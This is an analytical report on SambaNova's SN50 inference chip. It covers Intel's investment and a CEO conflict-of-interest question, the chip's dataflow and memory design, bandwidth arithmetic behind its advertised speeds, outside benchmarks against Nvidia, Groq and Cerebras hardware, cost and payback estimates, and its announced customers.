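Intel replies that its board actively oversees such conflicts, and that before Tan became chief executive it already owned shares in three of the four companies it disclosed. One of the three is SambaNova, in which Intel first invested in 2019, three years before Tan joined Intel's board. So Tan did not bring SambaNova to Intel, but that doesn't resolve the objection, because Intel committed another $60 million after he took charge.

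The experts had asked for more than recusal, saying Tan should have sold his portfolio, placed it in a blind trust (where he would have no say over it) or had the board set up a special committee to deal with the conflicts. Intel declined to say whether he had done any of these. Some lawyers consider special committees unnecessary in cases like this. One of the two experts, Daniel Taylor of the Wharton School, said a company shouldn't rule out good investments just because its chief executive is well connected. He later told Reuters he saw nothing inherently wrong with Intel's March disclosure.

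Intel's shareholders re-elected Tan to the board in May with about 99% of the vote, according to the totals Boardroom Alpha (2026) reproduced. They had the March disclosure by then, but Intel's share price had also roughly doubled in Tan's first nine months, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of SambaNova.

Intel Capital and A&E Investment, which Reuters lists among Tan's investment vehicles, both invested in the July round. The funds linked to Tan held 9.8% of SambaNova in the spring, a stake worth about $1 billion at the July price, slightly more than Intel's. American rules require Intel to disclose deals above $120,000 in which its executives have a material interest, so its next proxy statement, due in the spring of 2027, should show how much Intel paid.

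## How does SambaNova's chip work?

SambaNova's design relies on the fact that, during decode, the time a chip takes to generate a token depends mostly on how fast it can read its memory, and much less on how fast it can calculate.

### Why memory sets the speed

To generate a token, a language model uses most or all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains why this keeps a chip's arithmetic units busier in prefill than in decode. In prefill, when the model processes the prompt, the chip can apply each weight it reads to every token of the prompt at once, so the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. In decode, when the model generates one token at a time, the chip uses each weight once and has to read it again for the next token, which leaves its arithmetic units idle most of the time.

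Each decode step also reads the KV cache (key-value cache), which stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the model storing both a key and a value. Heads are the parts of each layer that use information from earlier text. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, its cache takes 1.3 GB for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for one of about 128,000.

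These quantities give the speed that one user sees:

tokens per second = (chips × bandwidth per chip × share of bandwidth used ÷ bytes read per step) × tokens per step

Bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from memory each second. Setting the share to 100% gives the ceiling. The bytes read per step are the model's active weights plus the KV cache. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, so only some of their weights are active for any one token.

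SambaNova's chief architect, Raghu Prabhakar, focused his August talk at the Hot Chips conference on the share of bandwidth used. According to SambaNova's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), decode took 75% to 97% of the running time in six setups the company analysed. The 97% figure came from a system serving a single request, the case that most favours SambaNova's argument.

Serving many users together lets the chip do more arithmetic per byte read, because it can read each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. The SN50 can do about 1,800 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, while a single user needs only two per one-byte weight (a multiplication and an addition). Counting only the weights, the chip could therefore serve about 900 users at once before arithmetic became the limit. KV caches would limit the number of users first, since users can't normally share them and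 900 caches at 1.3 GB each would overflow the fast memory of a whole rack.

### From small programs to dataflow

A GPU typically runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels. Each kernel reads its inputs from memory, performs one or a few operations, and writes the results back for the next kernel to read. During decode, most kernels finish quickly, so the time spent starting them and moving intermediate results adds up.

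SambaNova's RDU lays many operations out across the chip and passes results directly from one to the next. *SambaNova SN40L* (Prabhakar, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the company's engineers, is the fullest public account of how this works. It describes the chip SambaNova released in 2023, which has a grid of 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units connected by a network of programmable switches. A compute unit can multiply matrices or process long rows of numbers. A memory unit has a small amount of very fast memory and circuits that calculate where to read and write. Units at the edge of the grid connect it to the larger memories and to other chips.

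Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate the method with a short calculation: multiply two matrices, scale the result, transpose it (swap its rows and columns) and multiply again. The RDU handles it like this:

1. Before anything runs, the compiler (the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip) gives each operation its own group of compute units. The two matrix multiplications get the most because they involve the most work.
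2. The compiler places memory units between the groups as buffers, and sets the switches to route data from each group to the next.
3. The chip cuts the data into tiles and streams them through. While the second multiplication works on the first tile, the scaling step can work on the next one and the first multiplication on the one after that.
4. The transpose needs no compute units at all. A memory unit stores each tile in one order and reads it out in another.

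Running the four operations separately gives 39.5 calculations per byte moved to or from the large memory. Merging the first three raises this to 102.6, and merging all four raises it to 410.4. Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, needs about 150 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so only merging all four would stop memory from limiting its speed.

The chip is reconfigurable because the compiler can choose a new layout for each model. XPU.pub's *New Funding and Chip Whisk SambaNova to its Next Stage* compares it to an FPGA, a general-purpose chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA's configurable blocks are each equivalent to about 30 logic gates, while SambaNova's are whole calculating engines, which are less flexible but much better suited to AI.

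GPUs can merge operations too, and programmers have written merged kernels by hand for the most important ones. Prabhakar and colleagues write that the usual limit is about five operations, while their compiler can merge more than 20. On the RDU, an entire layer of a language model becomes one kernel. They report using about 85% of the available memory bandwidth this way, and write that Nvidia's H100 rarely exceeds 50%.

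The paper's speed measurements imply a lower share in at least one case. Sixteen chips ran a model with 8 billion parameters at 1,042 tokens a second. At two bytes per parameter, the chips had to read 16 GB for each token, or 16.7 TB a second, which is about 58% of the most they could read. Larger models probably reach a higher share, because each chip has more to read before it has to exchange results with the others.

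Dataflow leaves more work to software. According to ServeTheHome's *SambaNova’s SN50 RDU for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the SN50 has no hardware for managing memory, so software has to plan all memory use. Prabhakar and colleagues report that a burst of traffic in one part of the chip could slow an entire kernel, and that their compiler sometimes needed hints from programmers to merge operations well. Supporting a new type of model is therefore likely to take SambaNova more engineering work than one would expect from the chip's layout alone.

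### Three kinds of memory

No single kind of memory is both fast and large, so the RDU uses three. SRAM is on the chip, inside the memory units. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package. DDR is ordinary server memory, but SambaNova attaches it directly to the RDU instead of to the server's main processor.

| | SN40L (2023) | SN50 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 5 nm | 5 nm |
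| Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion calculations a second) | 638 | 1,600 |
| Speed on 8-bit numbers (same unit) | No separate 8-bit mode | 3,200 |
| SRAM | 520 MB | 432 MB |
| HBM | 64 GB | 64 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| DDR | Up to 1.5 TB | Up to 2 TB |
| Most chips that can work together | 16 | 256 |

According to SambaNova's SN50 datasheet (2026), SRAM holds the data in immediate use, HBM holds the active weights and the KV caches of current conversations, and DDR holds other models and saved prompts. The DDR figure is less certain than the rest, because SambaNova's product page, *Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) Chip*, lists a maximum of only 512 GB. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported in February that buyers could choose between 256 GB and 2 TB, so 512 GB may be the largest version SambaNova now offers as standard.

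DDR is too slow to run a large model from, but it can store models until they are copied into HBM. SambaNova hasn't published the SN50's DDR speed. If it matches the SN40L's 200 GB a second, 16 chips could read 3.2 TB a second. At that rate, a 70 GB model would run at no more than about 46 steps a second from DDR, but copying it into HBM would take about 22 milliseconds. SambaNova markets this for AI agents, which may switch between several models in one task. Saved prompts also help agents, because the system can skip the prefill for text it has already processed.

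SambaNova sells the SN50 in racks of 16 chips, split into two servers of eight. SambaNova's *Introducing the SN50 RDU* gives an average power draw of 20 kW per rack, low enough to cool with air. According to The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI*, the maximum is 30 kW, and operators who can't supply that much can cap the rack at 15 to 20 kW and lose a little speed.

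### What the older parts cost and gain

The SN50 calculates five times as fast as the SN40L if it uses 8-bit numbers, but it reads HBM no faster. By the formula above, the maximum speed for one user would be the same on either generation if the same number of chips read the same number of bytes. The SN50 improves on the SN40L by calculating directly with one-byte weights, serving more users at once, and connecting to far more chips.

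The bandwidth stayed flat because SambaNova chose HBM2E, a type of memory that chipmakers have since replaced twice in their leading chips. Nvidia's B200 GPU reads about 8 TB a second, so it takes more than four SN50s to match its bandwidth. Liang told The Next Platform that the chip doesn't need the latest memory because it calculates and communicates at the same time, and that HBM2E kept SambaNova out of the congested market for HBM3E. That is an advantage in a shortage. Patel and Singh note that the International Energy Agency expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. But the advantage may not last, because manufacturers are already winding down HBM2E production, according to ServeTheHome.

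SambaNova's datasheet lists a 5 nm process, though The Next Platform had guessed that the company moved to 3 nm to fit in more computing power. XPU.pub notes that staying on 5 nm made the chip cheaper to develop. A newer process would have fitted more circuits into the same area and used less power for each calculation. SambaNova instead used two dies (the pieces of silicon in a package) of about the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. The SRAM shrank by 17%, probably also to make room for more compute units. The gain in supply is harder to judge than with memory, because SambaNova avoids the queue for 3 nm production but Nvidia makes its Blackwell GPUs, including the B200, on a close relative of the 5 nm process.

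### What the 2024 paper tested

SambaNova originally promoted this memory system for a different use, running a "composition of experts", which is a set of separate models that each specialise in a field such as coding or translation. A mixture of experts, by contrast, is one model whose parts are trained together. Prabhakar and colleagues built a composition from 150 models of 7 billion parameters each, more than a trillion in total. Another small model read each prompt and picked an expert, which the system then copied from DDR to HBM and ran.

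The first set of tests compared the SN40L's speed with and without merged operations. Merging made prefill and training 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Decode ranged from no faster to 13 times as fast, depending on the model. Letting the chip start its own kernels, rather than having the server's main processor do it, sped up decode by another 1.4 to 8 times and prefill by at most 1.1 times. These results explain why SambaNova now sells the chip mainly for decode, but they don't show how the RDU compares with a GPU.

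They also compared a server of eight SN40Ls with Nvidia's DGX servers, which hold eight GPUs each:

| SN40L server's speed advantage | Over DGX A100 | Over DGX H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task, 8 prompts, 20-token answers | 6.6× | 3.7× |
| Whole task, 8 prompts, 200-token answers | 4.2× | 2.7× |
| Running the expert only, 1 prompt, 20-token answer | 2.0× | 1.5× |
| Running the expert only, 1 prompt, 200-token answer | 3.2× | 2.3× |
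| Copying an expert into HBM | 31× | 15× |

Prabhakar and colleagues measured the SN40L's times but estimated Nvidia's from published speeds and hardware specifications. Time spent copying experts accounts for much of the headline figures of 6.6 and 3.7, because a DGX with too many experts to fit in its HBM has to fetch them from the server's main memory over a slower connection.

That part of the estimate seems to understate Nvidia's speed. The paper uses over 1 TB a second for the SN40L server, which is the combined speed of its eight chips, but 64 GB a second for the DGX H100, which is the speed of one GPU's connection. A DGX has eight GPUs, and each needs only an eighth of the expert, so they could load their parts at the same time. The gap in copying speed may be several times smaller than the paper's figures imply, depending on how many of the connections share a path to the main memory.

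The rows for running the expert avoid this problem and are more relevant to what SambaNova sells today. They show an advantage of 1.5 to 3.2 times, even though the SN40L's HBM was no faster than the A100's and slower than the H100's. Dataflow is the most likely reason, though Nvidia's published speeds may not have been the fastest its hardware could reach.

### What 895 tokens a second would take

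In February SambaNova advertised a top speed of 895 tokens a second for one user on Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size as Llama 3 70B. The formula shows what that would require. At one byte per parameter, each step has to read 70 GB. (The KV cache adds only about 1% in a conversation as short as the one SambaNova specified.) A rack of 16 chips can read 16 × 1.8 = 28.8 TB a second:

28.8 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 411 steps a second

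Using 85% of the bandwidth would bring this down to 350. A long conversation would lower it further. With 128,000 tokens of context and a cache that stores each number in two bytes, even using all of the bandwidth would allow only about 255 steps a second.

So one rack writing one token per step can't reach 895. Reaching it would take at least 35 chips with perfect use of their HBM, or 41 at 85% use. Keeping all the weights in SRAM would also avoid the HBM limit, and SambaNova says its rival Cerebras does this with chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. The SN50 has so little SRAM that this would take about 162 chips, or more than ten racks.

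The remaining option is to write several tokens per step through speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step, reading its weights only once. It keeps the predictions up to the first wrong one, so the answer is no worse. Nvidia used a small model trained for this purpose, along with other software improvements, to make Llama 4 Maverick run four times as fast on its GPUs. One SN50 rack would need about 2.2 tokens per step to reach 895, or 2.6 at 85% of the bandwidth.

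SambaNova hasn't disclosed which setup it used. A footnote to its February announcement specifies 8-bit numbers and about 1,000 tokens each for the prompt and the answer, but doesn't give the number of chips or mention speculative decoding. The Next Platform also found the configuration unclear and wrote that SambaNova "models" the SN50's performance on this test, so the 895 figure was probably a projection rather than a measurement.

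The best clue to the SN50's advertised speed is in the SN40L paper. Prabhakar and colleagues measured 457 tokens a second on Llama 3.1 70B, using 16 chips, two bytes per parameter and speculative decoding. The SN50 has the same memory bandwidth, so halving the bytes per parameter should double the speed to 914 tokens a second, within about 2% of the advertised figure. They also ran a 405-billion-parameter model at 129 tokens a second, or at least 3.6 tokens per step, so 2.2 tokens per step is well within reach.

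One rack with speculative decoding is therefore the most likely setup, though the arithmetic doesn't rule out others. A group of 64 chips using 54% of their bandwidth would also reach about 895 without speculative decoding. That share is plausible, since SambaNova assumes 51% in its projections for 64 chips running a different model.

### Spreading one model over many chips

Adding chips raises the speed only if they can work on the same token together. The usual method, tensor parallelism, gives every chip a slice of each layer. The chips must then combine their partial results many times per token, and waiting for one another lowers the share of bandwidth in use. In an SN50 server, each of the eight chips has a direct link to the other seven, and further links run through switches to other servers. The chips can pass results directly from one chip's SRAM to another's while they keep reading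 the next weights.

A July test by the research firm SemiAnalysis fits the formula well. SambaNova's *SemiAnalysis Benchmarks SambaRack SN50 with Fast Inference on MiniMax M2.7* (2026) reports that a rack with all 16 chips working on each request reached about 800 tokens a second. With the rack divided into two groups of eight chips, each user got about 400 tokens a second, but the rack could serve more people.

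Only projections are available for larger systems so far. SambaNova projects that DeepSeek-R1, a large open mixture-of-experts model, would generate 200 tokens a second per user on 64 chips, 300 on 128 and 500 on 256, so quadrupling the chips would make it 2.5 times as fast. Projected bandwidth use is 44% to 51%.

Those figures probably assume many users at once. At 200 tokens a second, the 64 chips would read about 290 GB for every token that one user receives, far more than they would need to read the roughly 37 billion parameters DeepSeek-R1 uses per token. Serving many users whose requests use different experts would explain the difference. If so, the projection is more about keeping answers fast under load than about the fastest possible answer for one person.

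### Split inference

Since prefill needs calculation and decode needs bandwidth, an operator can give each stage to a different type of chip. In the system SambaNova demonstrated in Paris on the day of the funding announcement, four Nvidia H200 GPUs processed the prompt, built the KV cache and sent it over a network to a rack of 16 SN50s, which generated the answer. According to SambaNova's *SN50 Runs the Fastest MiniMax Speeds in the World* (2026), the company ran the system on vLLM, widely used open-source software for serving models, so that customers could keep their existing tools.

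Splitting the two stages is common practice and didn't start with SambaNova. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers already serve their models this way. SambaNova's version differs by using another company's chips for one stage. Mann (2026), in *Intel-backed AI chip startup SambaNova breathes new life into aging Nvidia GPUs*, thinks this would appeal to data centres that own older GPUs and lack the liquid cooling Nvidia's newest ones require.

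To move the cache, each SN50 has a 400-gigabit network connection that carries up to 50 GB a second. Sending Llama 3 70B's cache over one connection would take about 27 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens, which hardly anyone would notice, and almost 0.9 seconds for 128,000 tokens. Using several connections in parallel would shorten the wait, and the GPUs can start sending the first layers' results while they are still working on later ones. Any remaining delay comes before the first token and doesn't slow the rest of the answer. But an agent may face this delay repeatedly, because every file it opens or test result it receives is new text that needs prefill.

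The operator also has to store the model's weights on both sets of chips, which takes 70 GB on each set in the example, and both sets have to use the same cache format.

Matching the hardware to the workload may be harder. Summarising a long report takes a lot of prefill and little decode, while writing a program from a one-line request is the reverse. If the mix of tasks shifts, either the GPUs or the RDUs will be partly idle. An operator with only GPUs can reassign some of them from one stage to the other, as Nvidia did when it first demonstrated split inference on its own racks. RDUs can also run prefill, but dataflow gives them much less of an advantage there, so a customer that buys too many has few good uses for the surplus.

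## How fast and how cheap is the chip when it is measured?

Two outside firms have confirmed that the SN50 generates text very quickly for a single user, at least on one mid-sized model. As of early December 2026, no customer or outsider had published evidence that it is cheaper to run than a GPU. At the February launch, SambaNova claimed that the chip's top speed was five times that of competing chips and that its total cost of ownership, which covers the hardware, the power and everything else needed to run it, was a third of a GPU's.

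### The claim of five times the speed

SambaNova (2026) based its speed claim for the SN50 on an advertised 895 tokens a second on Llama 3.3 70B. That figure is very probably a projection. It is 4.9 times the 184 tokens a second that SambaNova gave for Nvidia's B200, which is a measurement from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs.

SambaNova did not disclose the number of chips or simultaneous users for either figure. The Next Platform assumed the Nvidia machine was a GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. SemiAnalysis lists that rack separately from ordinary B200 servers, which hold eight GPUs, so the 184 figure more likely came from eight GPUs or fewer. Both figures are top speeds, which are normally reached with only one user or very few.

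The comparison may also be uneven. A single SN50 rack could reach 895 tokens a second only through speculative decoding, which also works on GPUs. If SemiAnalysis ran the B200 without it, a fair comparison would run the SN50 without it too. One rack would then be limited to 411 tokens a second, at most 2.2 times the B200's speed.

SambaNova's claim of a fivefold speed lead over Nvidia's B200 looks weaker on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. XPU.pub gave 600 tokens a second per user as an example of what SambaNova expected from the SN50 on this model. Nvidia had already reported 1,000 from the B200 on gpt-oss in October 2025, so a fivefold lead would require 5,000. However, the 600 may not be the SN50's maximum, and Nvidia was promoting its own product.

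### Why speed and total output pull against each other

Because users can share each reading of the weights, a chip writes more tokens in total when it serves more people. But each extra user makes the step slightly longer, so everyone waits more for each token. Suppose an invented chip costs $3.60 an hour to own and run, takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights, and needs another millisecond for each user:

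| Users at once | Time per step | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 ms | 91 | 91 | $11.00 |
| 10 | 20 ms | 50 | 500 | $2.00 |
| 40 | 50 ms | 20 | 800 | $1.25 |
| 90 | 100 ms | 10 | 900 | $1.11 |

The faster an operator runs a chip for each user, the more each token costs, because the chip produces fewer tokens in total. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a setup in which raising the speed about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user, cut each GPU's output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. SemiAnalysis compares the slower setting to a bus and the faster one to a race car.

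A useful comparison fixes the speed per user and measures each chip's total output. SambaNova based its claim of a threefold cost saving on this kind of comparison. On Llama 3.3 70B, the SN50 and the B200 had about the same output per chip at 33 tokens a second per user. At 184 tokens a second per user, the B200's maximum, the SN50 produced 25 times as much. SambaNova then averaged its advantage across Llama, gpt-oss-120B and a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, "assuming a latency budget", meaning a limit on how long users will wait.

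The footnote doesn't give that limit, and the result depends heavily on it. On Llama alone, the SN50's advantage in SambaNova's own figures ranges from none for patient users to a factor of 25 for impatient ones. Even by those figures, a company that offers cheap chat at ordinary speeds would gain little from the chip. The case for it depends on customers who want fast answers, such as programmers waiting for a coding agent.

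### What outsiders measured

Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models and the companies that serve them, tested the split system of GPUs and SN50s that SambaNova demonstrated in Paris in July. The test used MiniMax M2.7, an open mixture-of-experts model with 230 billion parameters from the Chinese company MiniMax. With 10,000 input tokens, the system generated 763 tokens a second, according to Mann. SambaNova advertised up to 850 tokens a second on short prompts and over 450 on long ones.

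Peddie attributes the difference between 763 and 850 to continued optimisation in *SambaNova could cap AI CapEx*. Both figures came out on 8 July, so the 850 was more likely a peak or the result of shorter prompts. ServeTheHome reported that SambaNova was still showing a result of just over 750 at the Hot Chips conference in August.

Artificial Analysis ran the test and SambaNova released the results, but neither SambaNova's announcement nor Mann's article identifies who paid for the test. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) presents a rival benchmark and lists the benchmark's refusal of paid placement by providers as one of its differences from Artificial Analysis. This implies Artificial Analysis accepts such payments, but the claim comes from a competitor and isn't evidence that SambaNova paid for this result.

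The question of payment matters less because SemiAnalysis also measured about 800 tokens a second from this model in its own July test. Two firms measuring similar speeds is good evidence that the hardware can run this fast. However, SambaNova published both sets of results itself, and the SN50 was not yet in the official InferenceX benchmark in August.

Mann describes the system as several times faster than GPU-only providers but doesn't list their speeds. As a rough check, SemiAnalysis' published InferenceX results for the B200 on MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7 stop at around 110 tokens a second per user, so 763 is about seven times as fast. The claim of five times the speed therefore holds on this model against GPUs running ordinary software.

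The SN50 still ran well below the speed its memory bandwidth allows. MiniMax M2.7 uses about 10 billion parameters per token, or 10 GB at one byte each. A rack can read 28.8 TB a second, enough to read those parameters about 2,880 times, so generating 800 tokens a second used at most about 28% of the bandwidth for reading weights. SambaNova's engineers had reported about 85% for the SN40L. The SN50 chips probably spent much of their time waiting for one another because there was so little data to read at each step.

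There is much less evidence on total output. SambaNova wrote that the slower setting in the SemiAnalysis test, with about 400 tokens a second per user, was "starting to approach the fastest throughput of B200s". SambaNova more likely meant the B200's total output at its fastest setting per user than its maximum total output, which is far higher. SemiAnalysis measured 10,432 tokens a second per B200 at 37 tokens a second per user. That count includes the prompts, which were about eight times as long as the answers, so roughly 1,160 of those tokens were output. Matching that would be remarkable, because a rack of SN50s would have to serve about 46 people at 400 tokens a second each, with less than a quarter of the B200's memory bandwidth per chip.

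Output per chip also overstates the performance of a split system if the count leaves out the GPUs that handle prefill. SambaNova describes the SemiAnalysis result as a measurement of decode, whereas an ordinary GPU server does both prefill and decode.

### Faster software and faster chips

Since the B200, Nvidia has released the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 improved GPUs, and then the Rubin generation. Nvidia has promised to submit Rubin results to InferenceX, but SemiAnalysis had none to report in August.

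New software has increased GPU speed more than newer GPUs have. TileRT, an open-source program, combines a model's entire decode stage into one continuously running kernel, which is close to what SambaNova's compiler does on an RDU. SemiAnalysis tested it on GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, eight B200s reached 340 tokens a second for one user. The best earlier result, from a GB300 NVL72, was 181 tokens a second. With 1,000-token prompts, TileRT reached 494.

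Generating each token with GLM-5 requires reading about 42 GB, four times as much as with MiniMax M2.7, so 494 tokens per second on eight GPUs is arguably a more demanding result than 800 on 16 SN50s. TileRT wouldn't necessarily run MiniMax four times as fast, because delays between chips start to dominate at such speeds. It also had serious limits in August: it supported only a few models and served one request at a time on each server. But Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for the fast versions of their services. Part of SambaNova's advantage over GPUs exists because most people run slower software on them, and that part may not last.

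Nvidia also has a dedicated chip for fast decode, designed by the startup Groq, whose technology Nvidia acquired in December 2025. The Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 of these chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026: Nvidia presents Groq 3 LPX architecture* (2026), Artificial Analysis measured the rack at 3,431 tokens a second on Google's Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of context. The next-fastest public service reached 870. Artificial Analysis sent the LPX one request at a time through a private service, while the other services were sharing their hardware among customers, so the test conditions explain part of the fourfold lead. They probably also explain part of SambaNova's lead over GPU providers.

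Nobody has published results for the LPX and the SN50 on the same model. By the bandwidth formula, one SN50 rack could read Gemma's 31 GB of weights at most 929 times a second, not counting the time needed to read the large cache for 100,000 tokens. To match the LPX, it would have to generate at least 3.7 tokens each time it read the weights, so it would very probably be slower than the LPX on this model.

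The LPX is so fast because it keeps the whole model in SRAM, but a rack has only 128 GB of it. MiniMax M2.7 would need two racks at one byte per parameter, and the largest open models would need many more. An SN50 rack has 1,024 GB of HBM and, unlike the LPX, needs no liquid cooling. SambaNova isn't the fastest option for small models. Its position is therefore more defensible in running large models at high speed, where the LPX becomes expensive and ordinary GPU software slows down.

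Cerebras, the other well-known specialist in fast inference, also relies on SRAM. SemiAnalysis writes that Cerebras serves a 70-billion-parameter model faster than any eight-GPU server can. The closest thing to a shared test of Cerebras and the SN50 is the model gpt-oss-120B. Gao and colleagues measured 19 public services running it in the spring of 2026, and their speeds ranged from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second. The fastest, very probably Cerebras, ran at about five times the 600 tokens a second that SambaNova expected from the SN50.

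| System | Model and prompt length | Tokens a second for one user | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN50, number of chips undisclosed | Llama 3.3 70B, 1,000 | 895 | SambaNova, probably a projection |
| 16 SN50s and four H200s | MiniMax M2.7, 10,000 | 763 | Artificial Analysis, released by SambaNova |
| B200s, ordinary software | MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, about 8,000 | Up to about 110 | SemiAnalysis |
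| Eight B200s with TileRT | GLM-5, about 8,000 | 340 | SemiAnalysis |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B, 100,000 | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, released by Nvidia |
| Fastest public service | gpt-oss-120B, 10,000 | 2,988 | Gao and colleagues |

### Is it cheaper?

SambaNova put the saving at three times in its launch announcement and promised eight times the savings of B200s on gpt-oss in a post from the same launch. Its home page now features a television interview in which, according to SambaNova, Liang spoke of a tenfold lower cost of inference and a six-month payback.

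Only the threefold figure has a published derivation, and it is a ratio of tokens per chip. It equals the cost saving only if an SN50 costs as much to buy, house and power as a B200. If an SN50 cost 50% more, the saving would fall from three times to two, and if it cost half as much, the saving would rise to six times. SambaNova gave no price at the launch. Nine months later, Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026) reported that the Supermicro racks, which combine GPUs and SN50s, still had no public price, shipping date or benchmark.

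The eightfold figure can't apply at every speed. Nvidia put the B200's cost on gpt-oss at two cents per million tokens, and an eighth of that is a quarter of a cent. Nvidia's figure presumably assumes many users sharing each GPU, so SambaNova must be comparing the chips at a much higher speed per user.

MiniMax M2.7 offers a better check, because SemiAnalysis has estimated what it costs to run the model on GPUs. *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* assumes a very large cloud company that owns its chips, with an H200 costing $1.22 an hour. Its figures count input and output tokens together.

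| GPU | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 36 | 3,221 | $0.11 |
| H200 | 61 | 2,197 | $0.15 |
| B200 | 37 | 10,432 | $0.05 |
| B200 | 62 | 5,345 | $0.09 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 43 | 10,654 | $0.06 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 62 | 7,309 | $0.09 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 81 | 3,698 | $0.17 |

SemiAnalysis' estimated cost for the GB300 nearly triples when the speed per user nearly doubles. By SemiAnalysis' estimates, the H200, which SambaNova proposes to keep for prefill, costs about twice as much per token as the B200 at the slower setting.

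The B200's $0.09 per million tokens processed becomes roughly $0.81 per million output tokens, including the hardware and the prefill, because it processes about nine tokens for each one it writes. An SN50 rack that serves one user at 800 tokens a second writes 2.88 million tokens an hour. If it draws 20 kW, it uses 25 joules per output token, and at an assumed electricity price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, power alone costs $0.69 per million. Running the rack at its top speed is therefore very expensive, and any saving has to come from the slower settings. SambaNova has not published the rack's total output at those settings.

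### The six-month payback

SambaNova's *Turn your neocloud into a premium inference cloud* advertises "ROI in 6 months" to cloud companies. The page gives no rack price, electricity price or level of use, but SambaNova offers to work out the economics with each customer. SambaNova argues that users already pay extra for speed. MiniMax charges $1.20 per million output tokens for the standard M2.7 and $2.40 for the fast version, according to SambaNova's *The Premium Inference Moment Is Here* (2026).

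Those prices show how busy a rack would have to be. At $2.40, it takes about 417 billion output tokens to earn $1 million. Spread over six months, that is:

417 billion tokens ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 26,400 tokens a second

For every $1 million a rack costs, its owner would have to supply about 66 users with 400 tokens a second each, day and night. Each SN50 would then generate about 1,650 tokens a second, over 40% more than SemiAnalysis' figures imply for a B200 running at less than a tenth of the speed per user. A rack serving a single user at 800 tokens a second would earn about $30,000 in six months.

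This calculation understates revenue because it leaves out input tokens, which can bring in as much as output when prompts are long, although that income also has to pay for the GPUs. It also uses the $2.40 that MiniMax charges for its own fast version, and a provider offering 400 or 800 tokens a second might be able to charge more. A six-month payback is possible if racks are cheap, busy and serving customers who will pay well above today's price for M2.7. There is no public evidence for any of those conditions.

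Competition may instead push prices down. In October SambaNova added the newer MiniMax M3.1 Flash to its cloud and advertised it as 70% cheaper to use than its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *SambaNova* lists it at $0.20 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and gpt-oss-120B at $0.26. Gao and colleagues found prices for gpt-oss-120B between $0.20 and $0.65 in the spring, so SambaNova's price is near the low end of that range. These prices are weak evidence that SambaNova's costs are low. According to XPU.pub, the company treats its cloud mainly as marketing, so it may be willing to lose money on it. The listing also doesn't show whether SambaNova runs the models on SN40Ls or SN50s.

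Hironobu Tamba of SoftBank Corp. came closest to a customer endorsement of the chip's economics when he said in SambaNova's launch announcement that the SN50 would match the best GPU clusters "with far better economics and control". He gave no figures, and SoftBank had not yet received the chips. Peddie also said any saving would depend on real installations matching the July test.

Matching it would also require steady demand for fast answers. SemiAnalysis argues that specialised chips are harder than GPUs to switch to ordinary service when that demand drops. If an SN50 rack is busy only half the time, its hardware cost per token doubles.

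## Who is buying the chips, and can SambaNova supply them?

SambaNova has announced dozens of customers since 2018 but has rarely disclosed how much they were buying. Figures are available for three deals from 2026. Vector Core Compute, a cloud company that two of SambaNova's investors set up, committed $3.5 billion. The server maker Supermicro is planning for 10,000 chips. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, part of the University of Texas at Austin, has $3.5 million to spend on hardware.

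| Stage | Date | Customer | Quantity | Published price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | Chosen in 2024 | Texas Advanced Computing Center, first system | Undisclosed | None |
| Installed | By February 2026 | SoftBank Corp., older systems | Undisclosed | None |
| Installed, according to the customer | May 2026 | General Compute | SN40Ls and SN50s, number undisclosed | None |
| Installed | June 2026 | Vector Core Compute, Los Angeles | SN40Ls, number undisclosed | None for this site |
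| Installed or being built | By July 2026 | OVHcloud, SCX, Infercom, Argyll | Undisclosed | None |
| Ordered or selected | February 2026 | SoftBank Corp., SN50s | Undisclosed | None |
| Ordered or selected | June 2026 | Vector Core Compute, all sites | Undisclosed | $3.5 billion |
| Ordered or selected | July 2026 | JPMorgan Chase | SN40Ls and SN50s, number undisclosed | None |
| Ordered or selected | November 2026 | Texas Advanced Computing Center, expansion | Twice the existing system | $3.5 million |
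| Planned | April 2026 | TEPCO Systems | Undisclosed | None |
| Planned | October 2026 | Oracle | SN50s, number undisclosed | None |
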